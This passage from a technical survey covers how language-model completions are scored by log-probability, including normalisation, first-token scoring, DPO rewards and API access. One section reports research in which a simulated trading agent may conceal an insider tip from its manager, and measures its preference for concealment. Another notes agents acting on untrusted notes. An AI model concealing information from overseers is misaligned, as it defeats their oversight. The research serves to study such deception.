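Dividing by characters gave the best score for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and PMI did so for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and dividing by characters for seven, and Gu and colleagues chose characters, which takes less computation. Using the prescribed rule instead of each model's best rule lowered scores only slightly on average. The largest loss was 1.1 percentage points, on BoolQ, and most were below half a point.

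BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, shows how a scoring rule can raise accuracy by accident. Some models did slightly better when Gu and colleagues divided each answer's total log-probability by its number of characters, because "yes" has one letter more than "no". Suppose a model gives " no" a probability of 0.54 and " yes" 0.45. The totals are −0.62 and −0.80, so " no" wins. Dividing by three and four characters, counting the leading space, gives −0.207 and −0.200, so " yes" wins. This division raises accuracy if the totals favor "no" too often, but the spelling of the two words is a poor reason to use it. Gu and colleagues chose the total instead. They also rejected PMI for this task, arguing that a model should be able to produce such common words without a correction.

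Qian and colleagues criticise OLMES for choosing its rules by convention and by the accuracy they yield, and instead apply their own criteria for pretraining scores. On their small models, dividing by characters was ahead in three of the four languages, all but Spanish, but it won only 55% of its pairwise comparisons. PMI was best at separating scores from chance, winning 66% of comparisons on that criterion, but it won only 18% on steady improvement. On three larger models, its win rate for separation from chance fell to 17%. So the case for characters as a default is fairly weak, and the case for PMI seems to depend on model size as well as the task.

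Scoring rules still seem to vary after OLMES. Like OLMES, OPEN-1B reports the better of the cloze and lettered results. But Qian and colleagues (2026) recommend one rule for all tasks, and *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), which describes a new model design, reports ARC Easy accuracy using both total log-probability and mean log-probability per token. Reporting both requires no extra model runs, since they come from the same log-probabilities, and it lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the rule.

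### Characters or bytes

Evaluators often copy a metric's name from one paper to the next without its formula. The harness's most common length-normalised metric is `acc_norm`. EleutherAI's post describes it as normalised by bytes, as do Biderman and colleagues and *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark. The code in the current documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, divides the total by the number of characters. A separate metric, `acc_bytes`, divides by bytes. The descriptions already differed in 2024, when Gu and colleagues wrote that the harness normalises by characters.

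For plain English text, dividing by bytes gives the same score as dividing by characters, because UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit, space and common punctuation mark. Letters such as "é" and "ø" take two bytes, as do Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic letters, and most Chinese and Japanese characters take three. If every option consists entirely of three-byte characters, dividing by bytes makes each score a third of what dividing by characters would give, but the ranking stays the same.

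The ranking can change when the options have different mixtures of characters. Suppose a Chinese quiz about companies has "谷歌" (Google) and "Amazon" among its options:

| | 谷歌 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Total (invented) | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| Characters | 2 | 6 |
| Bytes | 6 | 6 |
| Mean per character | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Mean per byte | −0.5 | −0.7 |

"Amazon" has the higher score when normalizing by characters, and "谷歌" when normalizing by bytes. Similar cases can arise with mathematical symbols, or with accented letters when two scores are close. A leading space can also matter for short options. Gu and colleagues count it as part of the answer's length, so " no" is three characters long. These details matter little in the lettered format because the options are usually single letters of equal length.

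### Two-way preference and candidate mass

A ranking discards the size of the gap between completions. To keep it, an evaluator can convert the totals back to probabilities and compute what share completion A has of the probability given to A and B together. This is the *two-way preference*:

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L(A) − L(B))))

For " Canberra." against " in the ACT.", it is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050) = 0.73. The right-hand side shows that the result depends only on the *margin*, the difference between the two totals, which is one nat here. A margin of zero gives 0.5, and three nats gives 0.95.

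*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this calculation in a guessing game about animals. For each animal, the researchers ask a model whether it fits all the answers so far, and rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they sum to 1. They then discard any animal whose "Yes" probability is below 0.2.

The same idea extends to more than two completions by dividing each probability by the sum over all of them. *Decision Readouts for Text-Mediated Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for eleven ratings from 0.0 to 1.0, with the end-of-text token included in each. The researchers take both the most probable rating and the average of the ratings weighted by their shares. They warn that this normalisation doesn't calibrate the shares. If a model gives an event a share of 0.8 in many cases, the event may occur in far fewer than 80% of them.

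The sum in the denominator is the *candidate mass*, the total probability that the model gives to the supplied completions. In the example it is 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185, so the model gives the other 81.5% to continuations that the evaluator didn't supply. The two-way preference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would still be 0.73 if both were a million times smaller. In the animal game, probabilities of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.70 for "No" give the same result as 0.003 and 0.007, although with the second pair the model would almost always reply with something else. The harness's Brier score doesn't reflect the candidate mass either, because it sums the squared differences between each option's share and the correct answer (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

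Candidate mass, in turn, doesn't show how the model divides the probability among the completions, so a mass of 0.185 could belong almost entirely to one of them. It also doesn't show what makes up the remaining 0.815, which might be contrary answers or other wordings of the same ones. The sum is a proper probability only if the completions are mutually exclusive. Without an end token, the probability of "New York" already includes that of "New York City", so adding the two counts some responses twice, and the mass can even exceed 1.

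Some evaluators compute shares from length-normalised or PMI scores, but Qian and colleagues point out that these shares are no longer the model's probabilities. The share of " Canberra." in the example is 0.73 from totals, 0.51 from means per byte, 0.40 from means per token and 0.02 from PMI. Dividing by length also shrinks the margins between scores, which pulls the shares towards an even split. A share close to 0.5 may therefore mean that the model gives the completions similar probabilities, or only that the completions are long.

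When an evaluator keeps the completions fixed and changes the context, the quantity of interest is the change in the margin. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, measured this change in models that read images. They gave each model its own earlier reasoning about one image, then a similar image with a different correct answer. The margin was the mean log-probability per token of the new answer minus that of the old one. Removing the evidence from the earlier reasoning moved the margin towards the new answer by 2.07 nats on average across 16 models, while removing an equal length of other text moved it by only 0.06.

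When each completion's score is compared across contexts, anything that stays constant cancels, including L₀, so PMI and totals give the same change. Totals and per-token means can still disagree, even about which completion the shift is towards. Suppose a new context raises the total of " Canberra." (two tokens) from −2.0 to −1.4 and that of " in the ACT." (five tokens) from −3.0 to −2.0. By totals, the lead of " Canberra." shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6, so the shift is towards " in the ACT." By per-token means, " Canberra." trails by 0.4 before and 0.3 after, so the shift is towards " Canberra."

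## What a higher score says about a model's preference

When one completion scores higher than another, evaluators often write that the model "prefers" it. This can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about output, that the model is more likely to write this text than the other one. It can be a claim about a stable preference, that the model would still favour the same answer if the evaluator reworded the question, swapped the labels or changed an irrelevant part of the context. Or it can be a claim about belief, that the model contains the information that this answer is true. The score is calculated the same way in all three cases, but a claim about belief needs much more evidence than a claim about output.

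### Reading the scores before sampling

In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) argues for reading a model's judgement from the scores without generating any text. For tasks such as detecting figurative language, Katz ends the prompt just before a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, computes the surprisal of each number, and takes the number with the lowest surprisal as the model's judgement. A generated answer takes more compute and doesn't show how close the other ratings came. Any explanation that comes with it may also be a rationalisation that played no part in the answer.

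Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a causal version of the argument. The scores exist before the software selects a token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and the sampler draws "No", the random draw produced that answer even though "Yes" scored higher. Shkolnikov uses the term *selection misattribution* for treating such an output as evidence of what the model preferred. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and reports their results separately.

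In the log-reading test, the context contains a twenty-line equipment log followed by a question about it, such as "Does the log record more than 5 entries in which something logged a warning?" The log determines the correct answer. Shkolnikov computed the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", then used an ordinary sampler to choose between the two answers.

Samplers often discard improbable tokens before drawing one. A sampler that keeps only the most probable tokens, until their combined probability reaches 0.95, can never draw "No" when "Yes" has a probability of 0.97. In Shkolnikov's test, the sampler could draw the false answer in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false, although the models mostly gave the truthful answer the higher probability. If that fraction holds for each model, roughly 5% of Gemma's answers and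 just over 1% of Qwen's were false across all 480 states.

Shkolnikov also had a random selector outside the model pick one of the two answers. It picked the false one about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The transcripts would have contained many false reports, but neither the model's scores nor any motive to deceive influenced the selection.

This is good evidence that an output can go against the order of the scores, at least for one-word answers to a question that asks for exactly those words. But users also care how often the model gives a false answer, which the order alone doesn't show. If the false answer has a probability of 0.2, one reply in five is false, whichever answer scored higher. When the false answer scores higher, the model may simply have miscounted.

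### When the written answer differs

The score of a single letter or word describes a model's output only if the model would start its reply with that letter or word. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the answer each model wrote with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability. The study tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset built from opinion surveys. Each question was asked ten times with the options reordered. On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

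Their MMLU results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Chat model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

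Comparing accuracies misses much of the disagreement between the two methods. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the accuracies differ by only 0.8 points, but the answers differ on 15.1% of questions. Both methods also rank the six models in the same order. First-token scores may therefore be adequate for ranking models by accuracy while misreporting how a particular model answers a particular question.

Some of the disagreement comes from replies that open with a word like "Sure", and some from refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. If most of the probability is on "Sure" or "I", the candidate mass is low, and the scores rank letters that the model is unlikely to start its reply with.

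Stricter instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six. An example question that ended in "Answer: C" did worse than this instruction, also for five of the six. With the example in the prompt, the first-token method gave "C" as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the instruction alone. The model's written answers were more evenly spread, so the first token was apparently copied from the example.

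A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), varied the prompts and found that written answers were more robust than first-token choices. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose written answers and first-token choices agreed. Wang and colleagues had also found written answers more consistent across option orders for five of their six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, since a model that declines every version of a question is perfectly consistent.

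These models are now old, but the large gaps between log-probability and generated results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 on the cybersecurity benchmark RedSage-Bench suggest that the problem persists. However, Wang and colleagues scored only the first token, so the objection may not apply to methods that score the whole answer. They call for similar tests of those methods.

Scoring the whole answer brings a different problem, because a model can predict much of an answer from the answer's own first words. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, encountered this problem in model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to update one fact. To check that an edit hasn't changed other facts, researchers often measure accuracy under teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a reference answer and counting how many of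 its tokens the model ranks first at their positions.

Liu and colleagues had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 questions in its own words. A second language model judged that about 33% of the answers agreed with the reference. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on the questions with agreement and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly distinguished facts the model could state from facts it couldn't. Some reference tokens are easy to predict whatever the question was, such as those of "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts". Even among the questions with agreement, only 0.5% had every reference token ranked first, so greedy decoding would almost never have produced the reference's exact wording.

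Predictable endings also affect log-probabilities, but the effect mostly cancels when two answers share the same ending. If the answers are "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "Illinois Institute of Technology", the shared words add about the same amount to both totals, so the difference comes mostly from the first word.

Liu and colleagues consider such pairwise comparisons too permissive. If an edit changed a model's answer from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Stanford", the model would still pass the test as long as "Illinois" scored above "Massachusetts". They propose comparing the model's whole probability distribution straight after the question, before and after the edit. This comparison detects a change in any direction, but it doesn't identify which answer now has the highest probability.

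Fan and colleagues saw the same limitation in their study of models that read images. When they removed the evidence from a model's earlier reasoning, the margin moved towards the new answer, and the model wrote that answer more often. But the share of replies that matched neither the old nor the new answer also rose, from 8.35% to 26.50%, which a score comparing only those two answers can't show.

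A model can strongly prefer one completion to another even if it would almost never write either. Suppose two replies of about a hundred tokens have total log-probabilities of −150 and −160. The two-way preference for the first is above 0.9999, but its probability is about 10⁻⁶⁵. Almost any specific text of that length is this improbable, so a low probability alone doesn't make the comparison meaningless. But the evaluator can't use the result to predict what the model will write. To claim that the model tends to agree with users, for example, the evaluator needs many pairs with varied wording and should also check some generated replies.

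*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between being able to produce a response and producing it reliably. A response with a probability of 0.001 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand samples, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get something else. If training raises the probability to 0.01, the response's score rises by 2.3 nats, but that user still has a 99% chance of getting something else.

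### Why contrasts are safer than levels

Shkolnikov's trading test casts the model as Alpha, an automated trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys the company's shares. A manager called Amy then asks a question such as "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" The fixed completions are "Yes" and "No", and the result is the two-way preference for the answer that conceals the tip. The scenario reconstructs an experiment by Scheurer et al. (2023), who had GPT-4 generate its actions and reports.

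Shkolnikov varied what Amy already knew. In one condition, the context stated that she had no information about the trade beyond Alpha's report. In the other, it stated that she already knew about the tip. The answer had no financial consequences. When Amy was uninformed, the preference for concealment was higher by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Question wording | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
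|---|---|---|
| Positive, where "No" conceals | 59 | 25 |
| Negative, where "Yes" conceals | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

An example of the negative wording is "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?" The effect has the same direction in all four cases, but its size differs so much between the two wordings that the average describes neither well. Shkolnikov warns against quoting the averages without the separate results.

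Shkolnikov interprets only the differences between conditions, not the absolute level of the preference. A simple model shows why. Let c be the margin, in nats, that comes from the model favouring concealment, and b a standing preference for the word "No" over "Yes". The total margin in favour of concealing is then:

- positive wording: c + b
- negative wording: c − b

Suppose c is zero and b is 1. The two-way preference for concealment is then 0.73 with the positive wording and 0.27 with the negative one, although the model has no tendency to conceal. An evaluator who used only one wording would report a clear preference for or against concealment, depending on the wording. If the evaluator instead keeps the question the same and changes what Amy knows, b appears in both margins, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

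It cancels exactly only when the change is measured in nats. A change in percentage points also depends on the starting level, because the same change in nats moves the two-way preference less near 0 and 1. For example, a 2.7-nat rise in the margin raises the preference by 59 points if the margin goes from −1.5 to 1.2, but by only 8 points if it goes from −5.0 to −2.3. These margins are invented, but they match Gemma's two results, so the gap could come largely from the scale and not from a weaker response to Amy's knowledge. Evaluators should therefore report the change in both nats and percentage points.

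A contrast also cancels only what the two conditions have in common. The sentence that informs Amy says that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public", which nearly answers her question. Some of the shift towards admitting the tip could come from this repetition rather than from what Amy knows. Shkolnikov's follow-up used more closely matched sentences, but it was inconclusive about whether Amy's beliefs caused the shift.

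The model also has to detect the difference between conditions. Shkolnikov checked this with factual questions about the context, such as whether Amy already knew about the tip. The checks didn't establish this for the conditions that varied whether concealment would protect or forfeit the trading gains, so the test can't show whether money influenced the answers.

Even a real effect may not reflect a preference for what the prompt mentions. In some conditions, the context included an instruction for Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. With the positive wording, this instruction raised the preference for concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when concealment forfeited them. A preference for profit should have lowered it in the second case. The comparison is exploratory because of the failed checks, but it's still a good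 reason not to name a preference after the instruction that seems to have produced it.

Two models can also write the same answer but differ greatly in how stable that answer is. Fan and colleagues studied cases where a model had first reasoned about one image and then correctly answered a question about a different one. They removed the evidence for the correct answer from the model's text and let it continue. The model returned to the old answer in 69.01% of cases, compared with 7.17% when the context had no reasoning about the earlier image. An evaluator who looked only at the first correct answer would have missed this difference.

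Reasoning can also change a preference, so a score taken without it may not match a reasoning model's answer in normal use. Fan and colleagues found that the text of the reasoning was enough to determine most answers. Models given their earlier reasoning without the image repeated their old answer in 53.3% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model.

Shkolnikov tested one contrast with and without reasoning. The context gave Alpha an objective and a reason to conceal the tip, and in one condition it also included a tactic for doing so. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen without reasoning, and by 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen with reasoning.

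In the experiment with reasoning, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated an answer before the evaluator scored one, so the score partly measured whether the model repeated itself. Shkolnikov therefore cut each text before the first sentence that stated an answer. The effect had the same direction in both models, which is somewhat reassuring. But the reasoning condition used only two of the six question wordings, so the effect sizes may not be directly comparable, and Shkolnikov didn't preregister this experiment.

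### Pairs of whole responses

An evaluator can also compare two complete replies, one of which people have judged to be better. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains models on such pairs. It starts from a *reference model*, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The method treats a log-ratio as a reward, called the *implicit reward*:

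r(x, y) = β × [log P_tuned(y | x) − log P_reference(y | x)]

Both terms are ordinary teacher-forced totals, and the constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair has an implicit margin of zero at the start of training, because the two models are then identical. The implicit reward therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's score.

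The implicit reward and the raw scores can rank the same pair differently. In this invented example, β is 0.1:

| | Reference model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −110 | −108 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −100 | −104 | −4 |
| Margin | −10 | −4 | +6 |

The implicit reward is higher for the preferred response by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The preferred response's raw score is still 4 lower, so the tuned model makes the rejected response about 55 times (e⁴) as probable.

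Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that this happens often. They define *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher probability. On AlpacaFarm, a common dataset, four tuned models (Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat) had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. Perfect training on perfect data should typically have given accuracies above 90% on the same pairs.

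Length probably explains much of the shortfall below 50%, since preferred responses are usually longer. When Chen and colleagues divided by length, accuracies rose to 53% or 54%, still barely better than guessing. Length therefore can't fully explain the low accuracy.

The rest seems to come from the reference model. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(β × change in margin), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the example, the loss starts at 0.69, the value for no change, and falls to 0.44. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls to −log σ(β × c), where c is the rejected response's lead in the reference model. Here c is 10, so the threshold is 0.31. Training can therefore steadily lower the loss on a pair without ever correcting its ranking.

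They observed this when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences. When the model did best on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

Chen and colleagues regard the raw ranking as more important in practice, since people sample from the tuned model and not from the ratio of two models. That is reasonable for judging which of two texts the model is more likely to write, but the implicit reward is a better measure of what training changed. Because the reference model scores the same words, the implicit reward cancels much of the effect of differences in length and rarity, as a contrast between contexts does.

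Neither measure shows whether the model writes good replies. Chen and colleagues also used a GPT-4-based evaluator to measure how often Pythia's generated responses beat a baseline's. Early in training, this win rate rose along with the ranking accuracy on the supplied pairs. As the model moved further from the reference model, the ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

Later work has tested whether implicit rewards carry over to new pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) measures this by the share of unseen pairs that a model ranks correctly, counting a tie as half. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, includes a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its implicit reward ranked the right response higher in 55.38% of pairs, compared with 69.97% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained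 to score responses.

Katz leaves open whether a larger gap between scores means a stronger preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared known differences in quality between responses with the implicit margins of several DPO variants. The variant that ranked pairs most accurately beat the next best by about 8 points, but its margins had a nonlinear relationship to the true differences. A less accurate variant had margins that tracked the size of the differences better. So a model can rank responses correctly even when its margins don't reflect how much they differ in quality. An evaluator who wants to use the margin as a measure of preference strength should first test it against known differences.

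### From scores to beliefs

If a model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is", Katz says it has learned that Paris is the capital of France, or at least that "Paris" more often ends such sentences in its training data. The distinction hardly matters for a well-known capital, but it does for a popular misconception, because people may write the false statement more often than the true one.

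Evaluators can also ask the model which completion it prefers, but the answer may disagree with the scores. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this on linguistic knowledge. The direct method compares, for example, the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method puts the same phrase in a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares the same two probabilities after the question. If prompting recovered the model's predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same distribution.

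Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Flan-T5 and three from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose the more plausible of two words (whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview), and to judge the grammar of sentences one at a time and in pairs. The direct method nearly always did best. The two methods agreed less as the task and prompt became less like next-word prediction.

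Both methods in this study use log-probabilities. In the grammar tasks, the direct method compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, while the prompted method compares those of "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2". The disagreement is therefore between scores in two different contexts, and scoring only "Yes" and "No" doesn't avoid it.

Hu and Levy suggest an analogy with the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics, where a speaker may know a rule but fail to apply it under pressure. In this analogy, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences reflect what it has learned about language, and its answers to prompts are its performance. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. This seems right for grammar, but the evidence comes from six old models, none of them chat models, and from prompts without worked examples.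 The argument also doesn't make direct scores a better measure than prompts for opinions or factual beliefs, where the probability of a sentence depends heavily on how often people write it.

A higher score after a question also doesn't show that the model favoured that answer before it read the question. Shkolnikov tested this with a guessing game. The context contains ten numbered options, an instruction to choose one secretly, and the reply "DONE". Every run has the same tokens up to this point, so the model's state is the same and no run can contain its own choice. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten.

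When the context stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, so it could retain a choice once the context contained one. Shkolnikov also sampled a choice and added it to the context, and the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

In the game without a stated choice, answers changed over repeated questions, similar to the changes that Luo et al. (2026) had interpreted as changes in a model's internal belief. With a stated choice, this drift almost disappeared. Each question adds tokens to the context, and the scores that follow depend on those tokens. The question itself can therefore change the scores, even if no earlier belief has changed.

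Shkolnikov accepts that models may contain belief-like representations, and cites Burns et al. (2022), who recovered information about truth from a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. Researchers can read the activations before asking a question, then alter them and see whether the answer changes. Completion scores can measure the size of that change.

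## What access to the model the method needs

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator can look up the probability of any token at any position. That is true of a model running on the evaluator's own machine, but most companies that serve models over the internet return much less, and some return only text. Four levels of access are common:

| Access | Exact | Approximate or only bounded | Cost |
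|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or full logits | any total, the whole row at each position | nothing, apart from rounding | hardware for the whole model |
| Prompt log-probabilities | the total of any supplied completion | sums over the whole vocabulary | one request per completion |
| Top-k log-probabilities of generated tokens | tokens that appear in the returned list | tokens missing from the list | one request per context for one-token answers, one per token for longer ones |
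| Sampled text | nothing | how often the model gives likely answers | grows as the completion gets less probable |

### Weights or full logits

An evaluator with the weights can compute every quantity described so far. Some, such as Pimentel and Meister's correction for word endings, need the whole row of logits. The weights also let the evaluator read and alter the model's activations, which no log-probability interface allows.

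The main cost is hardware. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran models with 7 and 15 billion parameters on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB for its weights alone, which takes at least eleven 80 GB cards.

Once the model is running, scoring takes little enough compute to allow very thorough experiments. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choices of an agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) depend on evidence it isn't authorised to use, such as an untrusted note naming a different recipient for an email. Each context had eight removable pieces of evidence, and they scored a fixed target, such as "recipient = alice@company.com", under all 256 combinations. With 1,350 targets, that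 makes 345,600 scores per model.

Their main score is the sum of the target tokens' log-odds, log q − log(1 − q), where q is a token's probability. This formula needs only the probabilities of the supplied tokens, so a server that returns prompt log-probabilities would have been enough.

### Prompt log-probabilities from a server

If the server returns a log-probability for each token it receives, the evaluator can send the context and completion together and add up the completion's log-probabilities. This gives the same total as a local run. The candidate mass of a list of completions is also exact, since it depends only on their totals.

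The evaluator has to send one request per completion, and each request repeats the context. Scoring four 20-token completions after a 1,000-token context therefore takes 4,080 input tokens. One-letter answers need separate requests too, because the server doesn't return the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. To check whether greedy decoding would have produced a completion, the evaluator also needs the most probable token at each position, which the server may not return.

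Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, needed this kind of access to judge a new version of a chat system from responses that an old version had already written. If the new version is twice as likely as the old one to write some response, that response counts double. The weight of response y is

W = exp(L_new(y) − L_old(y))

where both terms are teacher-forced totals. Because errors in the totals go through an exponential, the method needs accurate scores. Landesberg and Narayan therefore set out a contract that a scoring interface should meet. In a single call, it should return the per-token log-probabilities and their sum for a response to a chat prompt, and it should satisfy four conditions:

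- **Determinism.** Repeated identical calls must give the same result to within 10⁻⁷.
- **Additivity.** The log-probability of prompt and response together must equal that of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt. If the prompt scores −50 and the response −3, the whole must score −53.
- **Template and tokeniser provenance.** The interface must return fixed identifiers (hashes) for both. The evaluator should reject names that a provider can later point at a different version.
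- **Masking.** If the provider blocks some tokens for safety, the interface must report which ones, and whether it rescaled the remaining probabilities.

The additivity check can catch a token that spans the boundary between prompt and response, as in the "matron" example, because the joint text then has different tokens from the two parts tokenized separately. The masking condition matters because rescaling also changes the scores of permitted tokens. If the blocked tokens at a position had a total probability of 0.2, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.8 raises each log-probability by 0.22 nats.

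An interface that meets all four conditions could still consistently serve the wrong model. The conditions make errors easier to find, but at least two of them depend on the provider's cooperation, because an evaluator can't verify the template or the masking from the scores alone.

### The clone test

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The responses came from Llama 3.3 70B. One of the new versions they evaluated was a clone that used the same model and system message but a different random seed. The seed affects which text the software samples but not the probabilities, so both versions should give every response the same score, and every weight should be 1.

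They summarised the weights by the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (ΣW)² / ΣW²

This equals the number of responses if all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if a single response has nearly all the weight. For the clone, it should have been 100% of the sample, but it was 26.2%. For three versions that did differ from the original, it was between 0.4% and 0.7%, so the scores contained some information about which versions were similar.

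The paper gives two different explanations for the shortfall. The results section suggests mismatched tokens, non-determinism in the interface, or different conditions during sampling and scoring. The limitations section names non-determinism and floating-point differences in summing the log-probabilities. Neither passage reports an experiment to separate these causes. Comparing token IDs, as Amin and colleagues did, could have ruled out mismatched tokens. Non-determinism is also hard to reconcile with the contract, since an endpoint whose repeated calls always agreed to within 10⁻⁷ couldn't produce errors of this size. So either the endpoint didn't fully meet the contract, or its scores changed between runs in a way that repeated calls didn't detect.

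The figure of 26% is also a poor guide to the typical error. The effective sample size would be 26% if 4,960 of the 4,961 responses had a weight of exactly 1 and the last one had an error of 4.8 nats, which gives it a weight of about 122. It would also be 26% if every response had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, which is 0.003 nats per token for a 400-token response. The clone's weights had a very heavy tail, so a few large errors seem more likely than many small ones.

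An error of 1.2 nats can reverse the ranking of two completions if their scores differ by 0.5 nats, but not if they differ by 10. The clone test is therefore a strong reason not to exponentiate the total log-probabilities of long responses, and a weaker reason not to rank completions.

The versions generated text at a temperature of 0.7, and the paper says that the log-probabilities match the exact sampling distribution because the software discarded no tokens. That is correct only if the engine also computed the returned log-probabilities at 0.7, which depends on its settings. A mismatch can't explain the clone result, since the same setting applied to both scores, but it could have distorted the weights of the other versions.

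Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new responses and grading them, which needs no log-probabilities. Their preferred way to do this ranked 94% of pairs of versions correctly, compared with 38% for the unadjusted weights. The weights did poorly both because the scores were unreliable and because the old version rarely wrote the kind of response that the new ones typically write. They say they can't cleanly separate the two causes.

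### Top-k log-probabilities and censoring

Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for text the model generates. At each position, the evaluator gets the chosen token and a list of the k most probable ones, where k is often 5 or 20. The list is usually enough to score one-letter answers. The evaluator asks for a letter, lets the model generate one token, and looks up A, B, C and D in the list.

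If a letter isn't in the list, its probability is *censored*, which means that the evaluator knows only an upper limit. Suppose an interface returns these five tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | A | B | C | The | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

D is missing from the returned tokens, so its probability is at most 0.004, the lowest one returned. The five returned probabilities add up to 0.994, so D's probability also can't exceed the remaining 0.006, which all the missing tokens share. The first limit is lower here, but the second would be lower if the remainder were 0.001.

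Evaluators fill the gap in different ways. In their work on detecting when an endpoint's model changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the lowest value returned in the same response. Kumar and colleagues use a fixed floor of 10⁻⁵, or −11.5 nats. An evaluator could also treat the missing probability as zero. The choice has these effects in the example:

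| Probability given to D | Log-probability | Margin of A over D | Two-way preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest returned, 0.004 | −5.5 | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| Fixed floor, 0.00001 | −11.5 | 11.4 | 0.99999 |
| Zero | −∞ | infinite | 1 |

The two-way preference hardly changes, and the candidate mass is between 0.980 and 0.984 whichever value is right. But the margin could be 5.4 nats or more. An evaluator can therefore report probabilities from censored data with some confidence, but should avoid averaging margins, since a few filled-in values could determine the average.

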